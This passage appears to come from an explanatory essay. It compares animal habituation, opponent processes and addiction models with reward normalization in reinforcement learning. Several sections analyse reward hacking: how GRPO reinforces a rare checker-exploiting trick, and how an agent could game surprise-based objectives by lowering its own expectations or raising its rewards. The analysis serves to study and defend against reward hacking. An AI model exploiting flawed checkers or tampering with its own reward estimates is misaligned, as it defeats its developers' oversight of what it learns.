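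A learner can keep seeking a reward after its prediction error falls to zero, because the error only corrects its value estimates, and it chooses actions based on those estimates. After a hundred presses of a lever that gives a reward of 1, the learner predicts the reward accurately, but it still prefers that lever to one it values at 0.5. Similarly, an agent that has fully learned a reward hack can keep using it even when the reward no longer produces a prediction error.

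In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) propose defining an agent's happiness as its prediction error. In their example, an airline passenger receives a free drink just as the crew announces that the engines have failed. The drink is a positive reward, but the announcement lowers the passenger's expectations so much that the error is negative and the passenger is unhappy. They prove that an agent with perfect knowledge of its world has an average happiness of zero, because good and bad luck cancel out. Lasting happiness requires pessimism, meaning that the agent expects less than the world provides.

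Robb Rutledge and colleagues had 18,420 people play a gambling game on their phones and report every few rounds how happy they were. Daswani and Leike fitted their definition of happiness to these reports and got an average correlation of 0.56. A simpler model, in which happiness just follows recent winnings, reached 0.59. Players' expected winnings were very small, so the prediction error nearly equalled the winnings, and Daswani and Leike call their analysis inconclusive.

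### Agents that get used to their rewards

If expectations spoil pleasure, why would evolution favour them? Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, looked for an answer by giving artificial agents a reward with three parts:

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ).

The first term is the ordinary task reward r. The term with weight w₂ represents habituation, because it subtracts Q, the agent's current estimate of the value of its action. The term with weight w₃ represents comparison with a fixed aspiration level ρ. The agents learned from f, but Dubey and colleagues judged them by the task reward they collected. For each type of agent, they searched over the weights and aspiration levels and reported the best combination.

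The agents moved around a small grid with food worth 1 per step, poison, and a few squares that were hard to leave. The table gives the average total task reward on a seven-by-seven grid.

| World | Task reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
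| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Most of the benefit came from comparing rewards with an aspiration level. When that level is 0.95, every empty square gives −0.95, so the agent soon values visited squares less than unvisited ones and explores. An agent with only the task reward gets zero everywhere until it finds the food by chance. The designer helps by setting the aspiration level just below 1, which gives the agent a good deal of information about how much reward is available.

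Habituation helped mainly when the food moved or was far away. On a larger grid, adding habituation to comparison raised the average total from 103 to 130. To explain the gap, Dubey and colleagues built a simpler version of this grid, in which eating always sent the agent back to the start. One agent that used only comparison learned to take three steps to reach food one step away. It had apparently developed an aversion to the food because eating returned it to the start, which it rated very badly after many unrewarded visits. Habituation counteracts this because, when an agent expects a bad result, getting nothing counts as better than expected.

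The case of moving food shows most clearly what habituation does to a source of reward. In a simplified world of four squares, an agent with only the task reward learns that staying at the food is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100. With habituation and comparison both at full weight and ρ = 0.95, the value of staying must satisfy

Q = (1 − Q) + (1 − 0.95) + 0.99Q,

which gives about 1.04. When the food disappears, this agent receives a reward of about −2 and soon leaves. The agent with only the task reward receives 0, has a value of 100 to unlearn, and was still without food 50 steps later.

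The habituated agent still stays while the food lasts, because nowhere else looks better, even though its reward there has shrunk to about 0.01 per step. This kind of habituation helps an agent leave a source that has run out, but most hijacked rewards don't run out. In the boat race, for example, the boat kept earning points in the lagoon for as long as it circled.

Dubey and colleagues treat the reward f as a simple stand-in for momentary happiness, and by this measure their successful agents were often less happy than the others. This was clearest in a task with ten slot machines whose payouts drifted over time. The agent whose aspiration level rose throughout its life won the most, 34,609 against 32,220 for an agent with only the task reward, but its happiness kept falling. When all ten machines paid nearly the same, aspirations made the agents less happy without increasing their winnings.

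Low aspirations had the opposite effect. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 gets a reward of 0.1 for standing on an empty square, so it is likely to keep collecting that reward without ever finding the food. If an agent could choose its own aspiration level, lowering it would be an easy way to tamper with its reward. Dubey and colleagues did not test this because their agents could not control their reward, and they list the omission among the work's limitations.

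### Can an agent game its own surprise?

An agent might be harder to hijack if it sought the prediction error itself. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes this for agents that choose their own goals. Such an agent picks the goal with the greatest expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the errors it expects on the way. If the agent's estimates stay fixed while it does this calculation, the sum telescopes to

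U = V − V̂,

where V is the value the agent will actually obtain and V̂ is what it currently expects. A goal that is too easy holds no surprise, and one that it cannot reach brings no reward. Once the agent has learned a maze, V̂ equals V and the maze loses its attraction. An ordinary agent would gladly repeat the winning route for ever.

Gershman argues that this objective is hard to game by self-deception. An agent free to choose its rewards could assign a high reward to every situation, but it would then expect high rewards everywhere and never be surprised. The argument is theoretical, and he reports no experiments with such an agent.

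Normalizing reward against expectations removes the gain from hijacking only after the agent's expectations have caught up. If an agent that has learned to expect nothing sets the reward everywhere to 1, then with γ = 0.99 the true value V jumps to 100 while the agent's estimate V̂ is still 0, so the agent gains 100. Learning removes this gain over time, but the agent can then raise the reward to 2 and gain another 100. Gershman's basic model blocks this escalation by fixing the reward at 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Any version in which the agent sets the size of its rewards would need a similar limit.

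A more serious weakness is the estimate. Daswani and Leike had pointed out ten years earlier that an agent can keep its prediction error positive at every step by fixing its expectations low enough. If V̂ is −1,000 everywhere and γ is 0.99, the error at each step is

δ = r − 990 + 1,000 = r + 10,

so even a step with no reward is a pleasant surprise. They add that this agent would not do anything sensible, and that an agent trying to maximize its own happiness is no longer a reinforcement learner in the usual sense.

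Gershman has a partial answer. He notes that an agent could keep its errors large by slowing down its learning, but that it would then obtain less value. He also suggests mixing the two aims, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂.

However, an agent can raise its score without limit through pessimism, while the value it can lose is limited. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, V cannot exceed 100. With α = 0.5, an agent that performs perfectly and predicts its value accurately scores at most 50. An agent that fixes V̂ at −1,000 scores at least 500, even if it earns no reward. The objective is hard to game only if the agent cannot write to its own expectations, so those expectations require the same protection as the needs in Metoyer's grid world.

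The proposal is more useful against farming. An agent that seeks only surprise would leave the lagoon once it could predict the points. But it would also lose interest in the race as soon as it could win, and a chatbot has to keep answering the same kinds of question well every day. The mixed objective restores interest in familiar rewards, including those from hacks. Once the estimates are accurate, this objective equals αV, and multiplying every value by the same α doesn't change the agent's preferences.

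### Baselines and running averages

Developers normalize rewards to keep training stable. In the simplest form, the program subtracts a baseline from the reward to get the advantage. If a model finds a hack that scores 1 and the baseline rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the advantage of an honest answer that scores 0.6 falls from 0.2 to −0.2.

Subtracting a shared baseline lowers the reward for everything, much as lottery winners took less pleasure in breakfast. The hack and the honest answer lose the same amount, so the gap between them is still 0.4.

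The baseline in fact has no effect on the average direction of learning. The update changes the network's parameters in proportion to the advantage times ∇log π(a), the direction that makes answer a more probable. On average, the part of the update that comes from the baseline is

Σ π(a) · b · ∇log π(a) = b · ∇Σ π(a) = b · ∇1 = 0,

because π(a)∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a), and the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. For example, take a model that writes answer A with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2, and look at the internal score from which the network computes A's probability. A reward of 1 for writing A pushes that score up by 0.2, and a reward of 1 for writing B pushes it down by 0.8. The average push is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8, or zero, so giving both answers an extra point changes nothing on average.

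Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces noise. If two answers score 100 and 101, training without a baseline strongly reinforces whichever one the model happens to write. With a baseline of 100.5, the scores become −0.5 and 0.5, so the updates reflect the small difference between the answers. The proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged requires that the baseline not depend on the answer being scored. GRPO's group mean slightly violates this condition because it includes the answer's own reward, but in a group of eight the only effect is to shrink the average update to seven eighths of its size.

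A fuller form of normalization also divides by the running standard deviation:

r′ = (r − μ)/s.

If μ and s are the same for every answer, normalization shifts all rewards by a constant and rescales them by a positive factor. A policy whose average reward was J now averages (J − μ)/s, so the best policy remains the best. Daswani and Leike note that in reinforcement learning generally, multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the problem essentially the same.

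Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, whether a proxy reward is hackable depends only on how the proxy and the true reward rank the policies. Normalizing the proxy by a shift and a positive rescaling preserves its ranking, so a hackable proxy remains hackable.

Normalization does not make a hack any less rewarding, but it can affect which policy a learner finds. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, min-max scaling worked well and scaling by the mean and standard deviation failed almost completely, although both are linear transformations. Metoyer's agents farmed their artificial needs far more often when the training program normalized their advantages.

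### When normalization changes the best policy

The invariance fails if the program adds a constant at every step and the agent controls how long an episode lasts. Suppose an agent can finish a task in 10 steps for a reward of 1 or wander for 100 steps for a reward of 0. Adding 0.05 at every step gives it 1.5 for finishing and 5 for wandering. Subtracting a negative running mean can have this effect. Subtracting a positive mean has the opposite effect and can teach an agent to end the episode as fast as possible, even by crashing. The baseline in the policy update avoids the problem because the program subtracts it from the estimated total and does not change the individual rewards. A chatbot that receives one reward at the end of each answer also avoids it, since every answer gets the constant once, regardless of length.

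Rescaling the reward changes a model's incentives when another term, such as a penalty, is not rescaled with it. For example, a hack might score 2 points more than an honest answer but carry a fixed penalty of 1, so on raw scores it wins by 1 point. If the training program divides the scores, but not the penalty, by a standard deviation of 4, the hack's lead shrinks to 0.5 and the penalty is enough to deter it. If the scores later become more alike and the standard deviation falls to 0.5, the lead grows to 4 and the penalty is too small to deter the hack. Continuously normalizing the reward while keeping the penalty fixed therefore changes the penalty's relative weight throughout training.

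GRPO also scales rewards differently for each prompt, and this can change which policy is best overall. When answers score either 0 or 1 and a fraction p of them pass, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 for a prompt with a 50 percent pass rate and about 0.1 for one with a 1 percent pass rate, so dividing by it makes a gain on the harder prompt count about five times as much. If a change in behavior raises the pass rate by one percentage point on the harder prompt and lowers it by three on the other, the average pass rate falls. After scaling, though, the gain is about 0.10 and the loss is 0.06, so training reinforces the change.

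GRPO most strongly magnifies prompts with very few passes, which could favour hacks in particular. If a model can't solve a problem legitimately, its only passing answers may be ones that exploited the checker.

### One hack in a group of eight

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a prompt it cannot yet solve, and a flawed checker gives 1 to answers that use a certain trick and 0 to all others. The table shows the advantage GRPO gives each answer as the trick becomes more common.

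| Answers that use the trick | Advantage of each trick | Advantage of each honest failure | Total over the tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none left | 0 |

When one answer in the group uses the trick, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so that answer's advantage is 0.875/0.33, or 2.65. Each hacked answer is reinforced most strongly when hacks are rarest, but the total reinforcement of the trick peaks when half of the answers use it, because more answers are being reinforced. Very rare hacks are seldom reinforced because they seldom appear. If the model uses the trick 1 percent of the time, only about 8 percent of groups will contain it, and a group in which every answer fails provides no learning signal.

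As a trick spreads through a group of eight answers, the advantage of each answer that uses it falls from 2.65 to 0. This resembles habituation, except that the advantage of each honest failure falls at the same time. When seven answers use the trick, the one remaining honest attempt has an advantage of −2.65, so training pushes it down as hard as it pushed the first hack up. The pressure disappears only when all eight answers use the trick.

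At that point all eight answers have an advantage of 0, so training neither reinforces the trick nor reduces it. The model keeps the habit unless something else in training changes it. An honest answer that passes would not help, because its reward would also be 1. Alliesthesia, by contrast, can make a food unpleasant, so that the eater avoids it.

Fixing the checker does not immediately undo the damage. If the trick now scores 0 and all eight answers in a group use it, the group's mean is 0 and every advantage is still 0. GRPO compares answers only within the group, so the trick's earlier, higher scores have no effect on the advantages. The model starts to move away from the trick only when one of its answers does something else and passes. A method with a baseline near 1 from earlier training would instead give each use of the trick an advantage of about −1, much like the dip in a monkey's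 dopamine neuron activity when expected juice doesn't come.

### Getting bored with one thing at a time

Habituation is specific. A rat that has tired of one stimulus will work for another, whereas a shared average marks down everything together. The closest equivalent in reinforcement learning is the novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. A common version pays

β/√N(s),

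where N(s) counts the agent's visits to situation s and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Other situations keep their full bonus, so the agent has a reason to move on.

The decay applies only to the novelty bonus. In the boat race, the lagoon would soon have lost its novelty, but its targets would have kept giving full points. To stop the circling, the count would have to reduce the task reward itself. The program would also need a sensible rule for which situations count as the same. If it treated every new angle of the boat as a different situation, the lagoon would stay novel for a very long time. The agent would get no credit for exploring the course if all the water counted as one place. With simple counts, the bonus also never recovers, whereas an animal's interest does after a rest.

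Counting how often an agent has seen each image is impractical when it views the world through a camera, because hardly any image occurs twice. Many programs therefore have the agent predict what it will see next and use the size of its error as a reward bonus. Familiar places become predictable and stop producing a bonus, which creates an effect like boredom without an explicit count.

Pure noise defeats this scheme because the reward fades only as the agent learns to predict what it sees, and noise is unpredictable. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent could never predict the next picture, so it could keep farming reward from the "noisy TV" by changing the channel. The television drastically slowed learning to reach the goal, although some agents managed it after long training.

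One remedy is to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for its prediction error. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues built an agent of this kind in 2007, and Gershman notes that this approach keeps agents from getting stuck in unpredictable places. Static on a screen never becomes easier to predict, so an agent gets no reward for watching it. However, measured errors are noisy, which makes real progress hard to detect.

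Gershman's own proposal resists the television for a different reason. It uses errors in predicting reward and keeps their sign. If a slot machine pays 1 on half of all pulls, an agent that has learned the odds gets an error of +0.5 or −0.5 on each pull. These errors average to zero, so the machine has no further appeal. Several earlier methods reward the absolute size of the error, which is 0.5 on every pull, so an agent trained that way could keep playing indefinitely.

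## Tolerance, opponent processes and addiction

Tolerance is a reduced response to the same dose of a drug after repeated use. It could limit hijacking by weakening the reward from whatever the user takes too often, but the user can respond by taking more. The same adaptation also leaves the user feeling worse than before the dose when the drug wears off. Most people who try an addictive drug never become dependent on it, but tolerance probably doesn't explain why.

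### How cells and circuits adapt

Opioids such as morphine and heroin act on receptors that normally respond to the body's own opioid peptides. Within minutes of strong stimulation, enzymes attach phosphate groups to the receptor, and another protein then binds to it and stops it from passing on the signal, a process called desensitization. The cell may also pull the receptor inside and either recycle it or break it down. If breakdown outpaces replacement for long enough, the same dose has fewer receptors on the cell's surface to act on.

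Cells also compensate downstream of the opioid receptor. Opioids suppress the production of cyclic AMP, a messenger inside the cell, and over days of exposure the cell makes more of the enzymes that produce it. This brings production back towards normal while the drug is present, causing tolerance. Once the drug is gone, the extra enzymes produce more cyclic AMP than normal, causing withdrawal.

Cocaine acts on dopamine, and brain scans cited in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction* (Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues, 2009) consistently show fewer available D2 dopamine receptors in the striatum after long-term drug use. Scans taken only after drug use began cannot show whether the shortage came first. In 2006, Michael Nader and colleagues scanned monkeys before and after they began taking cocaine. Monkeys with fewer available receptors at the start took more cocaine, and cocaine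 then lowered the number further.

Nicotine receptors open, then desensitize, and with long exposure become more numerous, an exception to the pattern of receptor loss. *From Occasional Choices to Inevitable Musts* (Metin and Sengor, 2012) describes a model by Boris Gutkin and colleagues in which activation, this increase in receptors and a still slower opposing process occur on different time scales.

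Whole circuits adapt too. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* (Koob, 2013) distinguishes changes within the reward circuit from changes that recruit a different circuit to oppose it. An example of the second kind involves dynorphin, an opioid peptide that, unlike morphine, causes unpleasant feelings. Strong dopamine stimulation in the nucleus accumbens switches on the gene for dynorphin, which then appears to reduce dopamine release. Like satiety, this is a negative feedback loop, but dopamine activity triggers it rather than nutrients, so in principle it could respond to stimulation by an electrode or a laser, which does not cause satiety.

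Part of tolerance is learned. In 1982 Shepard Siegel and colleagues gave rats a large dose of heroin, which killed 96 percent of those that had never had the drug. Among rats with the same history of heroin use, the dose killed 64 percent of those given it in unfamiliar surroundings and 32 percent of those given it where they usually received the drug. The familiar surroundings predicted the drug, and the rats' bodies apparently prepared for it. Similarly, a hungry mouse's AgRP neurons become less active when it sees food, before it takes in any calories.

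### A high and the low that follows

Solomon and Corbit (1974), in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, proposed that the brain automatically opposes most strong feelings, pleasant or unpleasant. A stimulus sets off an a-process, which starts quickly and follows the strength and duration of the stimulus. The a-process sets off an opposing b-process, which builds up and fades slowly. The person feels the difference between the two processes. The b-process strengthens with repetition and weakens with disuse.

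*The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation* (Solomon, 1980) extends the idea of opponent processes to the "benefits of pain". Parachuting is the standard example. Beginners are terrified during the jump and relieved after it, while experienced jumpers feel less fear and longer elation afterwards.

With a drug, the signs are reversed, so the a-process is pleasant and the b-process is unpleasant. Suppose the a-process is 10 for the four hours the drug acts and 0 afterwards. Each hour while the drug acts, the b-process closes half the remaining gap to a ceiling, which is 2 for a new user and 8 for a regular one. Once the drug stops acting, the b-process shrinks by a quarter each hour. The table gives the resulting mood, with 0 as neutral.

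| End of hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 9.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 8.1 | −1.4 | −1.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Regular user | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | −5.6 | −4.2 | −3.2 | −2.4 |

Added up hour by hour until the low has faded completely, the dose's effect totals about 28 for the new user and about −7 for the regular user, so the regular user would have been better off without it.

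The next dose is still attractive. If the regular user takes another one at the end of the fourth hour, their mood an hour later is 2.3 instead of −5.6, a difference of 7.9. For the new user, the difference is 9.5. Tolerance has reduced the high in the fourth hour by about 70 percent, but it has reduced the immediate benefit of another dose by only 17 percent, because the opponent process lowers mood both with and without the drug.

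Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, meaning that an action becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. *Neuroplasticity of the extended amygdala in opioid withdrawal and prolonged opioid abstinence* (Kaplan and Thompson, 2023) distinguishes "reward craving" from "relief craving". People with reward craving report that they cannot stop once they start, while those with relief craving report that they cannot keep from starting again.

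A larger dose can restore the high for a time. Suppose the a-process is proportional to the dose and the regular user's ceiling stays at 80 percent of the a-process. The regular user then needs 3.25 times the original dose to get back to a mood of 8.1 in the fourth hour. An hour after that dose wears off, their mood is −18.

Tolerance to the pleasure of opioids tends to develop faster than tolerance to their effect on breathing, so a user who takes a larger dose to restore the pleasure also faces a greater danger from slowed breathing. Tolerance also fades during abstinence, so a dose that was once routine can be fatal after a break.

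### When the baseline moves

In the example, the b-process decays to zero if the user waits long enough. A user who takes a dose every eight hours doesn't wait that long, so the b-process is still at 2.4 when the second dose begins. George Koob and Michel Le Moal argue that frequent use also causes a more lasting change, in which the brain's reward system settles at a lower level.

In opponent-process theory, a drug's initial pleasurable effect (the a-process) triggers an opposing reaction (the b-process). The b-process has been attributed to "antireward" systems, circuits that limit reward and largely overlap with the brain's stress response. Their main signals include corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF), which helps produce the stress response, and dynorphin. As dependence develops, dopamine and opioid signalling in the reward system weakens and the stress signals grow stronger. *Impulsivity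 Derived From the Dark Side* (Zorrilla and Koob, 2019) describes a b-process that starts earlier, grows larger and lasts longer until it outweighs the a-process. The user then needs more of the drug just to feel normal.

Koob and Le Moal call this allostasis, or stability through change. A homeostatic system returns a variable to a fixed set point, while an allostatic one moves the set point to meet predicted demands. In the homeostatic model of hunger, a full animal has no reason to keep eating, but if each meal raised the set point, the animal could eat more every week and never be full.

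Much of the evidence comes from experiments that measure the weakest electrical current in the reward pathway that a rat will work for. All the main addictive drugs lower this threshold while they act, as if they made the current more rewarding. Koob cites studies in which withdrawal from cocaine, amphetamine, opioids, cannabinoids, nicotine and alcohol raised the threshold, in some cases for up to a week. The rise can begin within a single session of drug taking. Dezfouli and colleagues describe work by Serge Ahmed and Koob in which the threshold stayed the same in rats with limited access to cocaine but gradually rose in rats with extended access.

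Drugs that block CRF receptors prevented the rise in the threshold during withdrawal and also prevented compulsive-like drug taking in animals with extended access. However, two trials of such drugs in people with alcohol dependence, published in 2015 and 2016, found no reduction in craving.

Low mood can increase drinking in some people. Zorrilla and Koob describe an experiment in which 34 adults could give themselves alcohol through a drip in two sessions, one of which began with a procedure to worsen their mood. People who tend to act rashly when upset craved alcohol more, but only in the low-mood session. This supports the link between distress and drug seeking, but does not show that earlier drinking had caused the distress.

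Recovery is harder to explain if the baseline is permanently lowered. Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had become addicted to opioids in Vietnam and found that only 12 percent relapsed within three years of coming home. Many had presumably gone through withdrawal, but they had also left behind the places and people they associated with the drug. Either the baseline recovers in most people, or a low baseline is not enough to cause relapse.

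Levy, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis*, simulated a smoker who at first smokes to "feel high" and later to "feel normal". In their model, unhealthy behaviour shifts the reward thresholds in one direction and healthy behaviour shifts them back. The simulation has 21 changing processes and many adjustable parameters. They had no human measurements to test it against, so it shows that a reversible baseline is a coherent idea without showing that smokers have one.

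### Aversion as a faster brake

High doses of nicotine are unpleasant, which limits intake within minutes. Part of the mechanism lies in the medial habenula, a small structure near the centre of the brain. In 2011 Christie Fowler, Paul Kenny and colleagues found that mice lacking the α5 subunit, a component of some nicotine receptors, took much more nicotine than normal mice. When the researchers restored the subunit in the habenula alone, intake fell. Reducing the subunit in rats' habenulas left nicotine as rewarding as before, but high doses no longer dampened the reward system.

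The strength of this brake varies between people. A common variant of the gene for the α5 subunit makes the receptor less responsive, and smokers who carry it are more likely to become heavily dependent.

A user cannot overcome aversion by taking more, because a larger dose makes it worse. Alliesthesia similarly makes sugar unpleasant to someone who has swallowed too much of it. But aversion limits only how much nicotine a smoker takes at a time, so someone can stay below the unpleasant dose with every cigarette and still smoke for forty years.

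Some neurons in the cortex also appear to limit how rewarding cocaine is. In *Distinct populations of cortical pyramidal neurons mediate drug reward and aversion*, researchers used light to control one type of cortical neuron while animals received cocaine in one part of a chamber. The animals later spent more time in that part if the researchers had silenced the neurons during the cocaine sessions, and less if they had activated them. Changing the neurons' activity without cocaine did not affect where the animals went, so the neurons seem to alter the drug's reward. The cocaine results come from only five animals for silencing and four for activation.

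### Wanting a drug more while liking it less

In 1993 Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that addiction depends on the dopamine system becoming more sensitive to drugs and their cues with repeated use. They separate "liking", the pleasure of a reward, from "wanting", the pull of the reward and of the cues that predict it. In their theory, opioid signals in parts of the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum produce liking, and dopamine produces wanting. A user can therefore want a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

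If this theory is right, tolerance reduces the pleasure of a drug but not the pursuit of it, which is what a safeguard would need to reduce. The theory also explains why a cue can set off a relapse years after withdrawal has ended, which is hard to explain by relief from withdrawal alone.

Koob (2015) argues in *The dark side of emotion* that there is little independent evidence that separates wanting from liking. Koob developed the rival theory, and the objection seems too strong. Berridge's group found that rats with almost no dopamine left would not seek food, yet made the normal facial expressions of pleasure when sugar touched their tongues. There is also some evidence from humans. In a very small 1991 study, Richard Lamb and colleagues found that former heroin users would work for a dose of morphine so low that they reported no effect from it.

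The two theories are compatible. Withdrawal may drive someone to take the drug in the morning, and seeing a dealer may drive them to take it again a year after they quit.

### A signal that learning cannot cancel

Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, offers an explanation that needs neither tolerance nor withdrawal. A natural reward produces a smaller prediction error as the learner comes to expect it. Redish assumes that a drug adds a surge of dopamine, D, that no expectation can cancel. When the learner moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives the drug, the error is

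δ = max{γᵈ[R(s′) + V(s′)] − V(s) + D(s′), D(s′)}.

Here R is the ordinary reward, V is the learned value of a situation, γ is the discount factor and d is the time spent in s. This is the usual prediction error if D is zero, but if D is positive, the error cannot fall below D.

Suppose that food and a drug each give an immediate reward of 1, with no later reward, and that the drug also produces a surge, D, of 0.025. Redish used these reward and surge sizes in one simulation. If the learner corrects its estimate by half of each error, the value of the food settles at 1. The value of the drug also rises to about 1, but from then on the error stays at 0.025, so each dose adds 0.0125. The drug's value therefore keeps growing without limit, by 1 every 80 doses.

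This result depends on the maximum in the formula. If the formula were the usual error plus D, the drug's value would settle at 1.025, and the learner would treat it as slightly better than food.

Several observations fit the model. In Redish's simulations, raising the cost reduced choices of natural rewards about twice as steeply as choices of drugs. This is in line with evidence that addicts respond to price, but not very strongly. The model also implies that an experienced user has two bursts of dopamine, one at the cue and one when the drug arrives. Paul Phillips and colleagues had measured both in rats that had learned to associate a light and sound with cocaine.

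#### The prediction that failed

Redish also predicted that cocaine would not show blocking. In blocking, an animal first learns that a tone predicts food, and then receives the tone and a light together before the food. It learns little about the light because the tone already predicts the food, leaving no error to learn from. With cocaine in place of food, the error should always be at least D, so the animal should learn about the light as well.

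In 2007, Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested whether a cue that already predicts cocaine blocks learning about a new cue. One group of rats first took cocaine with a tone, while another took it without any signal. Both groups then took cocaine with the tone and a light together. In the final test, the light had become rewarding only for the group without earlier tone training. Cocaine did show blocking, so the rats had learned to predict it well enough to cancel the prediction error.

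Redish had already called unlimited growth in value "highly unlikely" and suggested that dopamine might become less effective with use. If each dose leaves dopamine 99 percent as effective as before, the additions in the example start at 0.0125, shrink with each dose, and total at most 1.25. This form of tolerance keeps the drug's value finite.

#### A baseline that rises with use

Dezfouli and colleagues gave the model a moving baseline:

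δ = max(r + V(s′) − Q + D, D) − (R̄ + κ).

Q is the learned value of the action, and R̄ is the running average of recent rewards. The new term κ starts at zero, grows slowly with each dose towards a maximum, and shrinks with each natural reward. Once the baseline R̄ + κ reaches D, the error can fall to zero. The drug's value then stops growing, and the model shows blocking.

The same baseline is subtracted from every other reward, which makes the simulated user impatient. Suppose a learner can get 1 point after one step or 5 points after four. The larger reward averages 1.25 points per step, so a healthy learner that takes it has a baseline of about 1.25. It subtracts this baseline for every step, which makes the quick option worth −0.25 and the slow one 0, so it waits. If drug use has raised the baseline to 2, the options are worth −1 and −3, and the learner takes the quick one. Dezfouli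 and colleagues cite animal studies in which long-term cocaine use increased impulsive choice.

Ordinary reward normalization also subtracts an average of recent rewards. The problem here is that κ raises the baseline above what the learner earns. A safeguard that detects the drug but lowers the value of everything else makes the alternatives less able to compete with the drug.

In another simulation, the learner had to accept an electric shock before it could get its reward. The shock deterred the learner from a natural reward no matter how long it had been taking that reward. It also deterred the learner from the drug at first, but not after long use. But if the shock came after the drug, it would have no effect under the formula, because the error cannot fall below D minus the baseline. Even a learner new to the drug would then accept any punishment. Dezfouli and colleagues call this prediction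 questionable.

#### Habits that overrule a plan

Keramati and Gutkin, who also wrote the homeostatic model, avoid this problem in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (2013) by modeling decisions as a hierarchy. The top level evaluates an abstract plan such as "get the drug", and the lower levels evaluate the movements that carry it out. Each level learns partly from the value one level up. The drug's dopamine surge adds a fixed amount at each step down, so the drug seems more valuable at lower levels.

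In their simulation, the reward is worth 10 and a later punishment is worth −16. For food, every level eventually reaches the net value of −6, and the animal gives the food up. For a drug, suppose the top level also reaches −6 but the value rises by 4 at each of the four levels below it. From top to bottom, the drug's values are then −6, −2, 2, 6 and 10. The animal therefore plans to abstain, even though its lowest-level habit is strongly biased towards the drug.

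Early in learning, the top level controls behaviour because it learns fastest. After long practice, the lower levels' estimates become more certain and those levels take over. Punishment therefore works only early on. The model also accounts for people who keep using even though they sincerely want to quit. It allows blocking because the value at each level is finite.

Ingo Willuhn and colleagues found a matching sequence in rats over three weeks of cocaine use. Dopamine responses to drug cues appeared first in the lower part of the striatum, which corresponds to the higher levels of the model, and later in the part that supports habits. Damage to the lower part prevented the later response. Keramati and Gutkin adopted the hierarchy partly because it could explain such data, so the match is not an independent test of their model. Their results also come from single simulated animals.

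Gutkin and colleagues' earlier model of nicotine shows how an opponent process could make a habit permanent. In the model, learning requires a minimum level of dopamine, and long exposure to nicotine strengthens a slow opposing process until dopamine falls below that level. According to Dezfouli and colleagues, the simulated smoker can then no longer learn that smoking does harm. They object that the simulated smoker also could not unlearn drug seeking when the drug stops coming, although real animals can.

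*Rethinking computational models of addiction* argues that such models reduce addiction to faulty brain signals, leave out its psychological and social side, and struggle to predict relapse. None of the models above explains why most people who try a drug do not become dependent.

### How many users become dependent

The usual figures for how many drug users become dependent come from two large American surveys. In 1994 James Anthony, Lynn Warner and Ronald Kessler reported the share of people who had ever used a drug who had at some point been dependent on it. In 2011 Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a later survey to estimate users' lifetime risk of dependence.

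| Drug | Had been dependent (Anthony and colleagues) | Lifetime risk (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | – |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Other stimulants | 11% | – |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |
| Psychedelics | 5% | – |

The surveys defined smokers differently, which probably explains part of the large gap for tobacco. Both covered people in ordinary households, so they missed many of the heaviest users, who may be homeless, in prison or dead. The figures also date from before fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, replaced heroin in much of North America.

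Tobacco has the highest rate in both surveys, although its high is mild and large doses are unpleasant. The intensity of the pleasure is evidently a poor guide to the risk. Smokers take a dose with every puff, many times a day, and can smoke while they work.

The percentages do not measure how often tolerance or aversion protects against addiction. Many people try a drug only once or twice, too few times for an opponent process to grow, and others stop because of the price, the law or their families. Kaplan and Thompson list genetics, chronic stress and low income among the risk factors for opioid addiction, and cite evidence that abuse and overdoses rose as doctors wrote more prescriptions. Dependence is also often temporary. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated that 84 percent of people dependent on nicotine and 99 percent of those dependent on cocaine would recover at some point in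 their lives.

### Mice that accept a shock

Animal experiments can hold supply, price and surroundings constant. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let male mice switch on their own dopamine neurons with a laser by poking their noses into a hole. Earlier experiments had shown that mice do not become sated with such stimulation. After about two weeks of training, every third stimulation came with a half-second electric shock to the feet.

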